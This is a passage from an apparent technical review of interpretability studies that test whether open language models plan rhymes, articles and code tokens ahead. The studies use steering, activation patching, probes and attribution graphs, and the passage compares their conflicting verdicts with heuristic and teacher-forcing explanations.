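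They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They computed their steering vectors from 85 of these lines and kept 20 for testing. Let $\mathbf{x}(p)$ be the model's activations at a chosen layer and position when it reads line $p$, and let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the lines from rhyme families A and B. The vector that steers from A to B is

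$$\mathbf{s}_{A\to B}=m\left(\frac{1}{|P_B|}\sum_{p\in P_B}\mathbf{x}(p)-\frac{1}{|P_A|}\sum_{p\in P_A}\mathbf{x}(p)\right).$$

They set $m$ to 1.5 because slightly exaggerating the difference worked more consistently than using it unscaled. They added the vector at the same layer to a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and let the model write the second line. For each model and pair of families, they used the layer and position where steering worked best, so the results show the best-case effect of steering rather than its effect at a typical layer.

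Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, steered second lines ended in the target rhyme about as often as unsteered ones rhymed correctly. The base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B did clearly worse, but they also rhymed badly without steering. Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

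### The cue problem

Suppose the first line ends in "wing", so the second line has to rhyme with it. A model could write most of the second line without taking the rhyme into account, then attend to "wing" at the end and pick a word that sounds similar. If researchers change the activations at "wing" to resemble those of "night", this model will rhyme with "night" instead and end the line in "light". A model that had planned its ending from the start would also end the line in "light".

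Maar and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of forward planning. They argue that changing an earlier position would predictably alter the later word only if that position represented the plan. But a position that stores only the cue would produce the same effect. The rhyme rates under last-word steering therefore show where the model gets the sound from, but provide very little evidence about when it chooses a word.

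### The regeneration test

The two kinds of model should differ in the words they write before the rhyme. If a model looks up the rhyme only at the end, there is no reason for the earlier words in the line to lead to a rhyme. The regeneration test, described earlier, checks this. In one couplet from Gemma2 9B, the first line ends in "brick" and the second is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then see how often the same model completes the second line with a word that rhymes with "brick".

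To estimate how often rhymes occur by chance, Maar and colleagues averaged how often the regenerated words belonged to the other rhyme families. All 23 models produced the right family more often than this chance rate. More importantly, steered lines led to the target rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to their own rhyme. In Gemma3 27B, the two rates were also similar for individual rhyme families.

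This rules out the simplest version of the cue explanation, since changing what a model looks up at the end would not change the earlier words. But two other explanations remain.

One confound is subject matter. Words in a rhyme family can also be related in meaning, as "night", "light" and "bright" are. A first line about the night may lead to a second line about stars, which could easily end in "light" whether or not the model was aiming for a rhyme. Steering might shift the subject in the same way, because the vector comes from the activations of real words, which have meanings as well as sounds. Averaging over many lines weakens this effect but does not remove it.

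The other concerns timing. A model could look back at the cue each time it writes a word and prefer words that go well with that sound. It might write "golden" because "light" would fit next, without having had an ending in mind two words earlier. This would still be planning, but only over a very short distance.

Maar and colleagues also compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each word of the second line. In one example from Gemma3 27B, steering changed the most likely next word from "it" to "all" right after the first word of the line. The rhyme can therefore affect a line early on, although a change of subject could do so too.

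### Choosing "a" or "an"

In another experiment, Maar and colleagues used the answer to a question as the later word. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and computed steering vectors from questions that strongly favored one or the other. They then steered the model near the end of new questions. Some of the new questions also strongly favored one noun, while others, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", suited both.

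In all 23 models, steering towards "whale" made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering towards "elephant" did the opposite. As with "an accountant", the model must compute the noun before it can match the article to it. The noun itself was harder to change. Steering worked fairly well on neutral questions, but when the question suggested a different answer, the target noun appeared much less often than it would have in answers to questions that suggested it.

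This is good evidence of backward planning, but only over a single word. The cue problem also applies here in a milder form, because steering at the end of a question may change how the model represents the question's subject. The model could then compute the new answer just before writing the article, without having stored any answer at the question mark.

The researchers tried a slightly longer distance with Gemma3 27B. They asked how many keys are left after four of seven are lost, and began the answer with "Now there". The model has to choose "is" or "are" before it gives the number. When they steered it towards the answer "1", it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. It never answered "1" when they supplied "is" by hand, so steering must have changed more than the verb.

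The keys question was unusual. Averaged over the ten test questions whose answer was three, steering produced "is" in only 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%, so the keys question alone accounts for nearly all of the effect on the verb. Steering in the other direction changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to "3". If one stored answer controlled both words, the verb and the number should have changed together more often.

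### Why the newline is a stricter test

The newline after the first line has no sound to rhyme with. If researchers change the activations there and leave the last word alone, a model that looks up its rhyme from the last word will keep the same rhyme. The rhyme can change only if the model copied something about it to the newline before starting the second line, and relies on that copy even though the last word still indicates the original rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues also located Haiku's planned word at the newline.

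Maar and colleagues found that newline steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. In these models, its effect was slightly weaker than that of last-word steering.

They also looked at features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into more readable parts. One feature in Gemma2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night". It also tends to be active on the newline after a first line ending in such a word, but not on the newline after the second line, when no more rhymes are due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the same words but not on the newline after them. This fits the finding that newline steering does not work in Llama.

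Ma and Rui focused on comparing the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the newline, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the larger models, these probes were much more accurate than probes on the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

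As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. Eight tokens ahead, it did no better than guessing from how common each token is, so the couplet result is not one that probes would get on just any text. But the control does not address the cue problem, because ordinary text has no cue. If the newline contains a record of the word "fright", a probe can learn that "night" is a likely ending even if the model has not chosen one.

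### Patching the newline

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched activations between pairs of prompts that were identical except for the word to rhyme with. In one pair, the first lines were "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They replaced the activations at one position in the first prompt with those from the second and counted how many completions rhymed with "fear".

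The words in each pair have similar meanings, such as "grief" and "pain" or "bliss" and "joy", so a change of subject is a less likely explanation here than in the steering experiments. Inserting activations from an unrelated sentence, or all zeros, at the last word almost never produced the new rhyme.

For seven of the 14 models, the table gives the percentage of completions with the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at once.

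| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the newline. The seven models left out of the table had newline rates of 7% or less. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect at the newline peaked at 63% in layer 33 of 62. The effect at the last word fell sharply around layer 30, just as the newline's effect rose. They call this a handoff, because the position that determines the rhyme moves from the word to the newline partway through the network. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the effect stayed at the last word and never appeared at the newline.

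These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. The 95% interval around the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%, and the individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The whole interval is far above zero, so the contrast with the other models is probably real, but five pairs are too few to show how the effect varies across rhymes.

Ma and Rui also repeated the comparison with steering vectors, using ten rhyme families and many more prompts. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline between layers 30 and 40 produced the target rhyme in 85 to 95% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering at the newline had no clear effect.

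A more serious limitation is that the prompts already contained the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme at the end. They show that Gemma-3-27B uses information stored at the newline to choose its rhyme, but they do not test whether that information also shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. A model that used it only to choose the last word would produce the same result.

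### The heads that carry the rhyme

To find the attention heads that move rhyme information from the last word to the newline in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attends to the last word, then patched the outputs of the highest-ranked heads. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of completions.

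In a stricter version, they let the changed last word influence the newline only through these five heads. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the rate they got by replacing all the activations at the best layer (63%). Randomly chosen heads and heads that attend to the comma had no effect. Adding more heads lowered the rate, to 32% with 15 heads. The five heads seem to carry most of the information, but the 90% figure is very imprecise because it comes from only five prompt pairs.

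Maar and colleagues had examined the other half of the route, from the newline to the second line, in Gemma2 9B. They steered at the newline and chose points in the second line where the steered and unsteered outputs diverge. After "And stood for years, enduring", for example, the unsteered model favours "every trick" and the steered model favours "sun and rain". They then ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of two attention heads, L30H3 and L31H15, at that point with those from the steered run.

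Let $d$ be the model's score for the first token of the steered continuation minus its score for the first token of the unsteered one. The share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is

$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{patched}}-d_{\mathrm{unsteered}}}{d_{\mathrm{steered}}-d_{\mathrm{unsteered}}}.$$

The heads recovered 89% of the effect in the "brick" couplet, and between 59% and 93% across the four couplets analysed. In one couplet they recovered 66%, but the model still slightly preferred its original continuation.

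Unlike Ma and Rui's patching, this experiment connects the newline to words that come before the rhyme. The two heads attend to the last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they contribute much to the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. Gemma2 9B may therefore use the stored rhyme mainly to prepare the last few words. Four chosen couplets are too few to show how typical this is.

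### A stored rhyme or a stored word

A model could pass the newline test without having chosen a word. Ma and Rui's five heads copy information from the rhyming word, but they may copy only its sound. In that case, the model might still choose the word that rhymes with it later. The evidence for a stored word was better in Haiku, where activating the feature for "green" produced lines ending in "green".

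Maar and colleagues tried something similar in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. They gave each model a first line ending in "tight" and steered at the newline towards either "night" or "light". Both words rhyme with "tight", so the rhyme sound alone could not favour either. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may develop in larger models. The result is tentative because they computed the steering vectors from only a handful of prompts. Those prompts also strongly suggested one of the two words, so the vectors may also reflect the prompts' subject matter.

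Changing the newline is often enough to redirect the rhyme, but Gemma3 27B can also rhyme without attending to the newline. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the newline or the last word, the model still rhymed and its lines still led up to the rhyme, though its regeneration scores were highest when it could attend to both. When they blocked attention to both, it could no longer complete the task well.

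Smaller models may store the cue at the newline and never use it for the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B with pairs of four-line poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third. Jacopin replaced the activations at the newline after that line, in every layer, with those from the other poem in the pair, and had the model write the whole fourth line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the newline differed between the paired poems, so the model had recorded something about the last word.

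Jacopin also steered at the newline with transcoder features, and found that a strong intervention there can change the first word of the line instead of the rhyme. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the injected word came first 703 times, and the rhyme changed little. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" still fitted the original rhyme. Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" in these models, which have at most 2.6 billion parameters, and does not claim to have refuted it.

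### "Universal" planning or a single model

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as one billion parameters. Ma and Rui conclude that only Gemma-3-27B has a causally active planning site at the newline, and that the other models rely on the rhyming word throughout.

Their measurements mostly agree. Both groups could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word in nearly every model, except some of the smallest in Ma and Rui's study. Both could also change it by intervening at the newline in Gemma-3-27B, but found little or no such effect in Qwen3 or Llama. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues' other positive case, so "only" applies to three model families. Size cannot fully explain the difference, because Gemma2 9B uses the newline and the 70-billion-parameter Llama does not.

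The disagreement is mainly about what counts as planning. Ma and Rui ran no regeneration test, so their results do not show that Qwen3 and Llama write without regard to the rhyme. These models could read the cue from the last word and still prepare for the ending, as the models' regeneration scores suggest, but those scores do not show that they choose an ending before starting the line. "Universal" is a fair description if it means that the coming rhyme influences some of the words before it, but too strong if it means that every model settles on a word at the line break and writes towards it.

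Comparisons of how well different models plan need further caution. Jacopin measured the steering vectors in three models and found that their lengths ranged from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying each by 1.5 may disturb some models much more than others. (Their ordinary activations may differ in size too, which would offset some of this.)

Simple methods can also miss an effect. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried six ways of redirecting rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, including steering and patching, and none produced the intended word. But these interventions came just before the rhyme and aimed at a particular word, whereas Maar and colleagues intervened a line earlier and aimed only at a sound. Hanna and Ameisen studied the circuits inside Qwen-3 and found that the models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead,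 which fits the narrower reading of "universal".

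## Feature circuits in open models: short-range planning found, long-range planning rare

Steering and patching can change a rhyme, but they reveal little about the steps between the first line and the rhyming word. Attribution graphs can trace some of those steps, and researchers outside Anthropic have been able to compute them for open-weight models since May 2025. The results suggest that these models prepare for the next word or two much more readily than for the end of a line.

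### Graphs for public models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of a library, developed by participants in the company's fellowship programme, and an interactive website hosted by Neuronpedia. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library in *circuit-tracer*. It covers the same steps as the Haiku study, from computing a graph to testing it by intervention, and handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open work on feature circuits had stopped at two billion.

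Each model also needs its own transcoders. Most of the public ones are per-layer transcoders, which are simpler than the cross-layer version used on Haiku. A per-layer transcoder imitates the neurons of a single layer. Leaving out a constant, its output is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell},$$

whereas the cross-layer version adds up contributions from the features of all layers up to $\ell$. Cross-layer features need a separate output vector for every later layer, so memory use grows with the square of the number of layers. In a joint review by five organisations in August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and their co-authors report that cross-layer transcoders imitated GPT-2 better, even with the same number of parameters, but that per-layer ones were not dramatically worse.

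Hanna and Piotrowski's group used the library to repeat two of the Haiku findings in Gemma-2-2B, though not the one about the poem. In one, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph included features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed these and boosted features for California, the most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. According to the joint review, the mechanisms found in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku.

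### Articles, verbs and measure words

Hanna and Ameisen used the library to study planning in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. (Jacopin describes the transcoders as cross-layer, but Hanna and Ameisen's appendix specifies per-layer transcoders.) They began with the choice between "a" and "an" in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is".

Of Hanna and Ameisen's 458 examples, 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". A model that always wrote "a" would score well overall, so they measured recall separately for each article (of the examples that need the article, the share where the model predicts it). Every model's recall for "a" was above 0.8. The two smallest models never predicted "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model's recall for "an" was above 0.8.

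A second task checked whether the small models failed because they could not compute the answer. The prompt described some animals leaving, and the model had to continue "Now, there" with "is" or "are" and the number remaining. When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the correct number. Without it, the smaller ones produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb.

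The graphs for the 14B model contain features for "accountant" that are active at "is", before the model has written the article, and that feed into features that promote "an". The "accountant" features seem simply to represent the word and not to be specific to planning. To find such features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked for ones that were active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the expected noun or responded to it in at least five of their ten strongest examples.

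They then set these features to zero in examples the model got right, and multiplied them by five in examples it got wrong. Zeroing made "an" less likely, and boosting made it much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the model tends to write by default. The earlier control, which used random features matched to the planning features in number and position, makes general disruption an unlikely explanation.

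An "accountant" feature could also favour "an" in a simpler way, if its output vector happened to resemble the vector that makes the model write "an". The feature would then raise the probability of "an" directly, and together with a general push towards articles, this could be enough to select the right one. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features again while freezing all the others, so that only the direct effect could reach the output. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. Much of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

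Boosting the same planning features in the middle of children's stories often made the model write the noun, but rarely with "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against a direct link between the noun and the article, and it suggests that these features influence which article the model writes only when the sentence already needs one.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit that happens to take several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar features and effects. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun in 30 to 40% of cases, which also suggests that the noun is partly independent of the article. Either way, the planning covers a very short distance, since the noun comes straight after the article.

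The 4B and 8B models seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. They had far fewer planning features active when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an". The 14B model had many planning features active in both cases, so its remaining errors probably have another cause.

The ability did not carry over evenly to other languages. In Spanish, where a model must choose "el" or "la" before a noun, no model's recall for "la" exceeded 0.6. The graphs contained few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Results were better in Chinese, though they came from only ten sentences. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Swapping the planning features between sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. Direct effects alone were about half as large, perhaps because some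 measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

### A late look back at the rhyme

To study couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked each model for a second line. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time. The researchers computed graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model.

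The graphs suggest that the larger models do little planning when they begin the second line. One couplet from the 14B model reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features for being near the end of a line of poetry activate. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where other features mark a line ending. Attention then brings features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, and these eventually lead to "laid".

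Because the graphs treat attention as fixed, Hanna and Ameisen tested this part of the account separately:

- Boosting the "near the end" features after three tokens of the second line made most models rhyme more than two tokens early. Some lines contained several rhymes in a row, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- Suppressing the same features reduced rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model, even though the models had rhymed successfully in every one of these examples.
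- Suppressing the "end of line" features on the first line had a similar effect.
- Redirecting the five attention heads most affected by the "near the end" features also reduced rhyming, but by 20 to 30 percentage points less than suppressing the features themselves.

These results support the account of a late look back, and the smaller effect of the five heads suggests that they are not the only route. (Neuronpedia (2026) now also offers graphs that trace attention, which could help to fill this gap.)

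To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases at best, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen consider this forward planning, but the cue problem applies to it, as it does to Maar and colleagues' steering at the last word.

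To test for backward planning, they checked whether the words of the new second line lead up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model complete each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line's wording suited that rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

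Yet steering did change the words in between. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling. The rhyme features therefore affect the whole line, but these changes don't seem to make the new rhyme easier to reach.

This null result is limited because the rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so the steering was incomplete. The comparison also appears to include lines in which steering never produced the new rhyme, which would make any preparation in the successful lines harder to detect. Hanna and Ameisen note that the results for the larger models lean slightly towards backward planning, and they conclude only that strong backward planning is absent.

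### Short phrases in prose

A few of the 14B model's couplets seem to work differently. In one that ends "in the night", the graph contains a feature for "night" that is active before the model writes the phrase. This feature might make the model write "in the" to prepare for "night".

Hanna and Ameisen collected features of this kind from the couplets and boosted them while the models continued fragments of children's stories. In one story, a girl called Mia originally "saw a cat and started to follow it", but with the "night" feature boosted, she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting "dream" often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream".

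They then checked whether each continuation contained the target word, whether it made sense up to that word, and whether the earlier words had changed to accommodate it. Larger models met the first and third conditions more often, but their continuations were no more coherent. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of continuations met all three. Most of these were stock phrases, and the researchers suggest that the models may simply be more likely to produce familiar word sequences that end in the target. That would satisfy their definition of backward planning, but it is much simpler than constructing a new line around a distant word.

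These features appear in only a small minority of couplets, and their effect depends on how strongly the researchers boost them. The experiment shows that the models can adapt a phrase to a word the researchers impose, but it doesn't show that they often select such a word without that intervention.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage models to plan backwards. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without having prepared for it. Reinforcement learning might encourage more planning, because a model that learns from its own output has to continue from the words it has already produced, but they did not test this.

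### Planning and improvisation in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues tried to develop a procedure for distinguishing planning from improvisation across many prompts. They found features with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct their input activations instead of approximating a layer's computation as transcoders do.

The first criterion, future-token encoding, requires a feature to promote a token that the model writes later. The second, precursor influence, is the suppression test described earlier. A feature that promotes the later token but affects it only when the model writes it counts as improvisation.

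Testing every feature would have required about four million experiments per prompt, so Nainani and colleagues first found a set of 20,000 to 30,000 features that recovered at least 60% of the model's next-token prediction. From these, they kept the features that promoted some later token and suppressed them in groups of about 50. When suppressing a group removed the later token, they traced the group back to the earliest feature whose suppression still removed that token.

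This procedure found no planning in the carrot couplet, where the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features behind "habit" responded to sounds, such as "et", and to phrases about compulsion, such as "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" itself mattered only at the last word. The researchers call improvisation their working hypothesis, which seems suitably cautious for a result from one couplet.

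For code, they took the first 60 basic Python problems that the model could solve and classified 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one problem, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python requires the index 1. When the model was choosing the comma after the list's name, a feature already promoted the "1" that it would write eight tokens later. When they suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the sorting rule. The comma makes sense only if something follows it, so this resembles choosing "an" because the next word will be "accountant".

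Another example is less convincing. The model has to find the $n$th tetrahedral number, using the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The procedure traces the plan for the "2" in $(n+2)$ back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. Language models cannot use later words, so the only information available at "find" is that the task is to write a function to find something. A feature there cannot be a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it changes the solution. Later features in the same group might still carry a plan.

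Nainani and colleagues also ran the base model, before instruction tuning, on the 24 classified problems. It solved all 11 in the improvisation group but only seven of the 13 in the planning group. In the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. However, they chose problems that the tuned model could solve, and the planning problems may be harder. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison also gave mixed results, with base models slightly better at choosing "a" or "an" and tuned models much better at choosing "is" or "are".

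### Other repeats of the Haiku poem

Jacopin repeated a different experiment from the Haiku study, the one that located the plan at the newline. Four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, combined with several public cross-layer transcoders, gave seven test cases. In each, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and added a feature for another word, at one position at a time.

As in Haiku, the change worked at only one position. But in six of the seven cases this was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and in the seventh it was the token before that. Making the change at the newline did not affect the rhyme. The new word reached a substantial probability in only two cases, 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B. Randomly chosen features also tended to affect their own favoured words most at the last token, though far less strongly. A single effective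 position is therefore evidence of planning only if it is well before the word.

Jacopin looked for features that directly promote rhyming words instead of computing a graph, explaining that no graph software was available for these transcoders on consumer hardware. Hanna and Piotrowski's group, however, had traced the Texas example with a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B. Jacopin's method could miss a more abstract plan. To reduce this risk, Jacopin also examined every feature active at the newline, and found that features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line.

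Automated methods may find more cases. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a program that groups and labels the features in a graph. An open-ended search with this program produced a graph for Gemma-2-2B with possible signs of planning, and the model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Because the continuation matches the possible plan, this case is a good candidate for an intervention, but the match doesn't establish that planning for "River" led the model to write "Fork".

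### Where the rhyme studies disagree

| Study | Models | Method | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs and feature steering | Changing the newline changes the last word and the words before it | Plans; features found in about half the poems |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4.6 | Editing a description of the newline | The edit changes the rhyme | Consistent in Haiku, about half the time in Opus |
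| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Swapping one word's component at every position | The last word and an earlier word change | Plans, in one couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Steering, and regenerating the rhyme without the first line | Steering changes the rhyme, and the rest of the line favours it | All plan |
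| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Probes and patching | Patching the newline changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Attribution graphs and feature steering | The new words in between make the new rhyme more likely | Forward planning, but no strong backward planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing features | An early feature for the rhyme affects the next word, a word in between and the rhyme | Improvises, in one couplet |
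| Jacopin, *Planning or Improvisation?* | Four open models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Feature steering, plus patching in Gemma 2 2B | Changing the newline changes the rhyme | Plan not recovered |
| Jacopin, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* | Gemma 2 2B | Six interventions just before the rhyme | The intended word appears | None worked |

Some of these differences come from the models. Ma and Rui applied the same patching test to every model, and Gemma-3-27B stood out. Gemma-2-2B also seems to differ from Haiku, since Nainani et al. and Jacopin looked for a plan in it with two quite different methods and found none, though a plan could take a form that neither method detects.

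Three groups disagree about Qwen3 mostly because they use different criteria for planning. Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues, and Ma and Rui could all change the larger models' rhymes by intervening at the end of the first line. The first two groups count this as forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui look for an effect at the newline.

The results for the words in between seem to conflict, possibly because the two studies tested them differently. Maar and colleagues found that these words favoured the right rhyme and, in steered lines, the new one. Hanna and Ameisen found no such benefit from steering. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so the model had only the remaining words to go on, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer its rhyme features. A weak hint in the second line could therefore raise the rhyme rate above chance in the first test but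 make no visible difference in the second, where the model already had a much stronger cue.

The comparison between Haiku and Qwen-3 mixes differences between the models with differences between the tests. In Haiku, the evidence for backward planning is that the line changed in ways that suited the new ending. In Qwen-3, the words changed too, but Hanna and Ameisen also measured whether the change helped. Haiku's changes look much more purposeful, as when an injected "rabbit" led to "the path of a lone white rabbit". Running both tests on the same couplets in both models would show how much of this gap comes from the models themselves.

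## Collections of heuristics as a rival explanation

A network could find moves like the knight sacrifice on g6 by adding up a great many shallow rules, without representing the mate that follows. Each rule looks only at the present board and is often wrong, but together they could pick the right move nearly every time. The score of output $y$ for input $x$ would be roughly

$$\mathrm{score}(y\mid x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,c_i(y),$$

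where $a_i(x)$ is how strongly rule $i$ applies to the present input and $c_i(y)$ is how much the rule favours $y$. No term in the sum stands for a later move or word.

A collection of heuristics can explain good play in new positions. It can even explain successful probes, because a probe can predict a later move from the current features that make that move likely. The heuristics can also reflect planning that the network doesn't do itself, since Leela learned from the results of a search, and language models learn from people who often knew how their sentences would end.

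### Why training might favour shallow rules

One reason to expect heuristics, which Jenner and colleagues mention, is the structure of residual networks, a class that includes transformers. Each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. For two layers $f_1$ and $f_2$ and an input $y_0$, the output is

$$y_2=y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big).$$

Information can pass through or skip each block of a residual network, so a network with $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ paths. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) tested how much these paths depend on one another in a 110-layer image classifier built from 54 blocks. Deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference, whereas deleting any layer of a conventional network reduced it to guessing. Errors rose gradually as more blocks were deleted or shuffled,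 much as an ensemble gets slightly worse with each member it loses. Most of the training signal came through paths only 10 to 34 layers long.

Heuristics suit such a network because each one needs only a short path. But a path of 10 to 34 layers passes through 5 to 17 of the network's blocks, which leaves room for several dependent steps. Looking ahead is also of little use for classifying small photographs, so the result is better evidence of what residual networks don't need than of what they would learn in chess.

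The way language models are trained may also lead them to rely on shallow rules. In training, a model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, even where it would have written something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this practice, called teacher forcing, can stop a model from learning to plan. They demonstrate this with a simple puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central starting node and one of them ends at a goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path between them.

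Only the first step requires foresight. Every later node on a path has a single connection leading outwards, so a model that is given the correct previous node can look up the next one in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

The cheat also removes most of the feedback that could have taught the model to plan. An easy solution is to start at the goal and trace the path back one node at a time. But once the model can look up the later nodes, it can learn this method only from its errors on the first node. If a path has $l$ steps and the model could learn any of $|C|$ operations for each step, it has to find one combination among $|C|^l$, and a nearly correct combination scores no better than a completely wrong one.

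Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 such graphs: GPT-2 Large, a smaller transformer, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end. Training them to write the path backwards largely solved the problem. Hiding the correct earlier nodes during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

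Couplets have a similar structure. Once a model has read "His hunger was like a starving", it needs little preparation to predict "rabbit". Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem affects stories, where a writer may have to decide on the backstory before writing the opening conflict, but they did not test this.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the failure of next-word training on graphs with two paths, where accuracy stayed at 50% however much training data they used. They then tried trees that branch at every step, so that a model could no longer find the next node just by looking up the previous one. Next-word training began to work on these trees, and it improved with more data and larger models. It therefore does not rule out planning, but it does little to encourage planning when the correct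 earlier words make the next one easy to predict.

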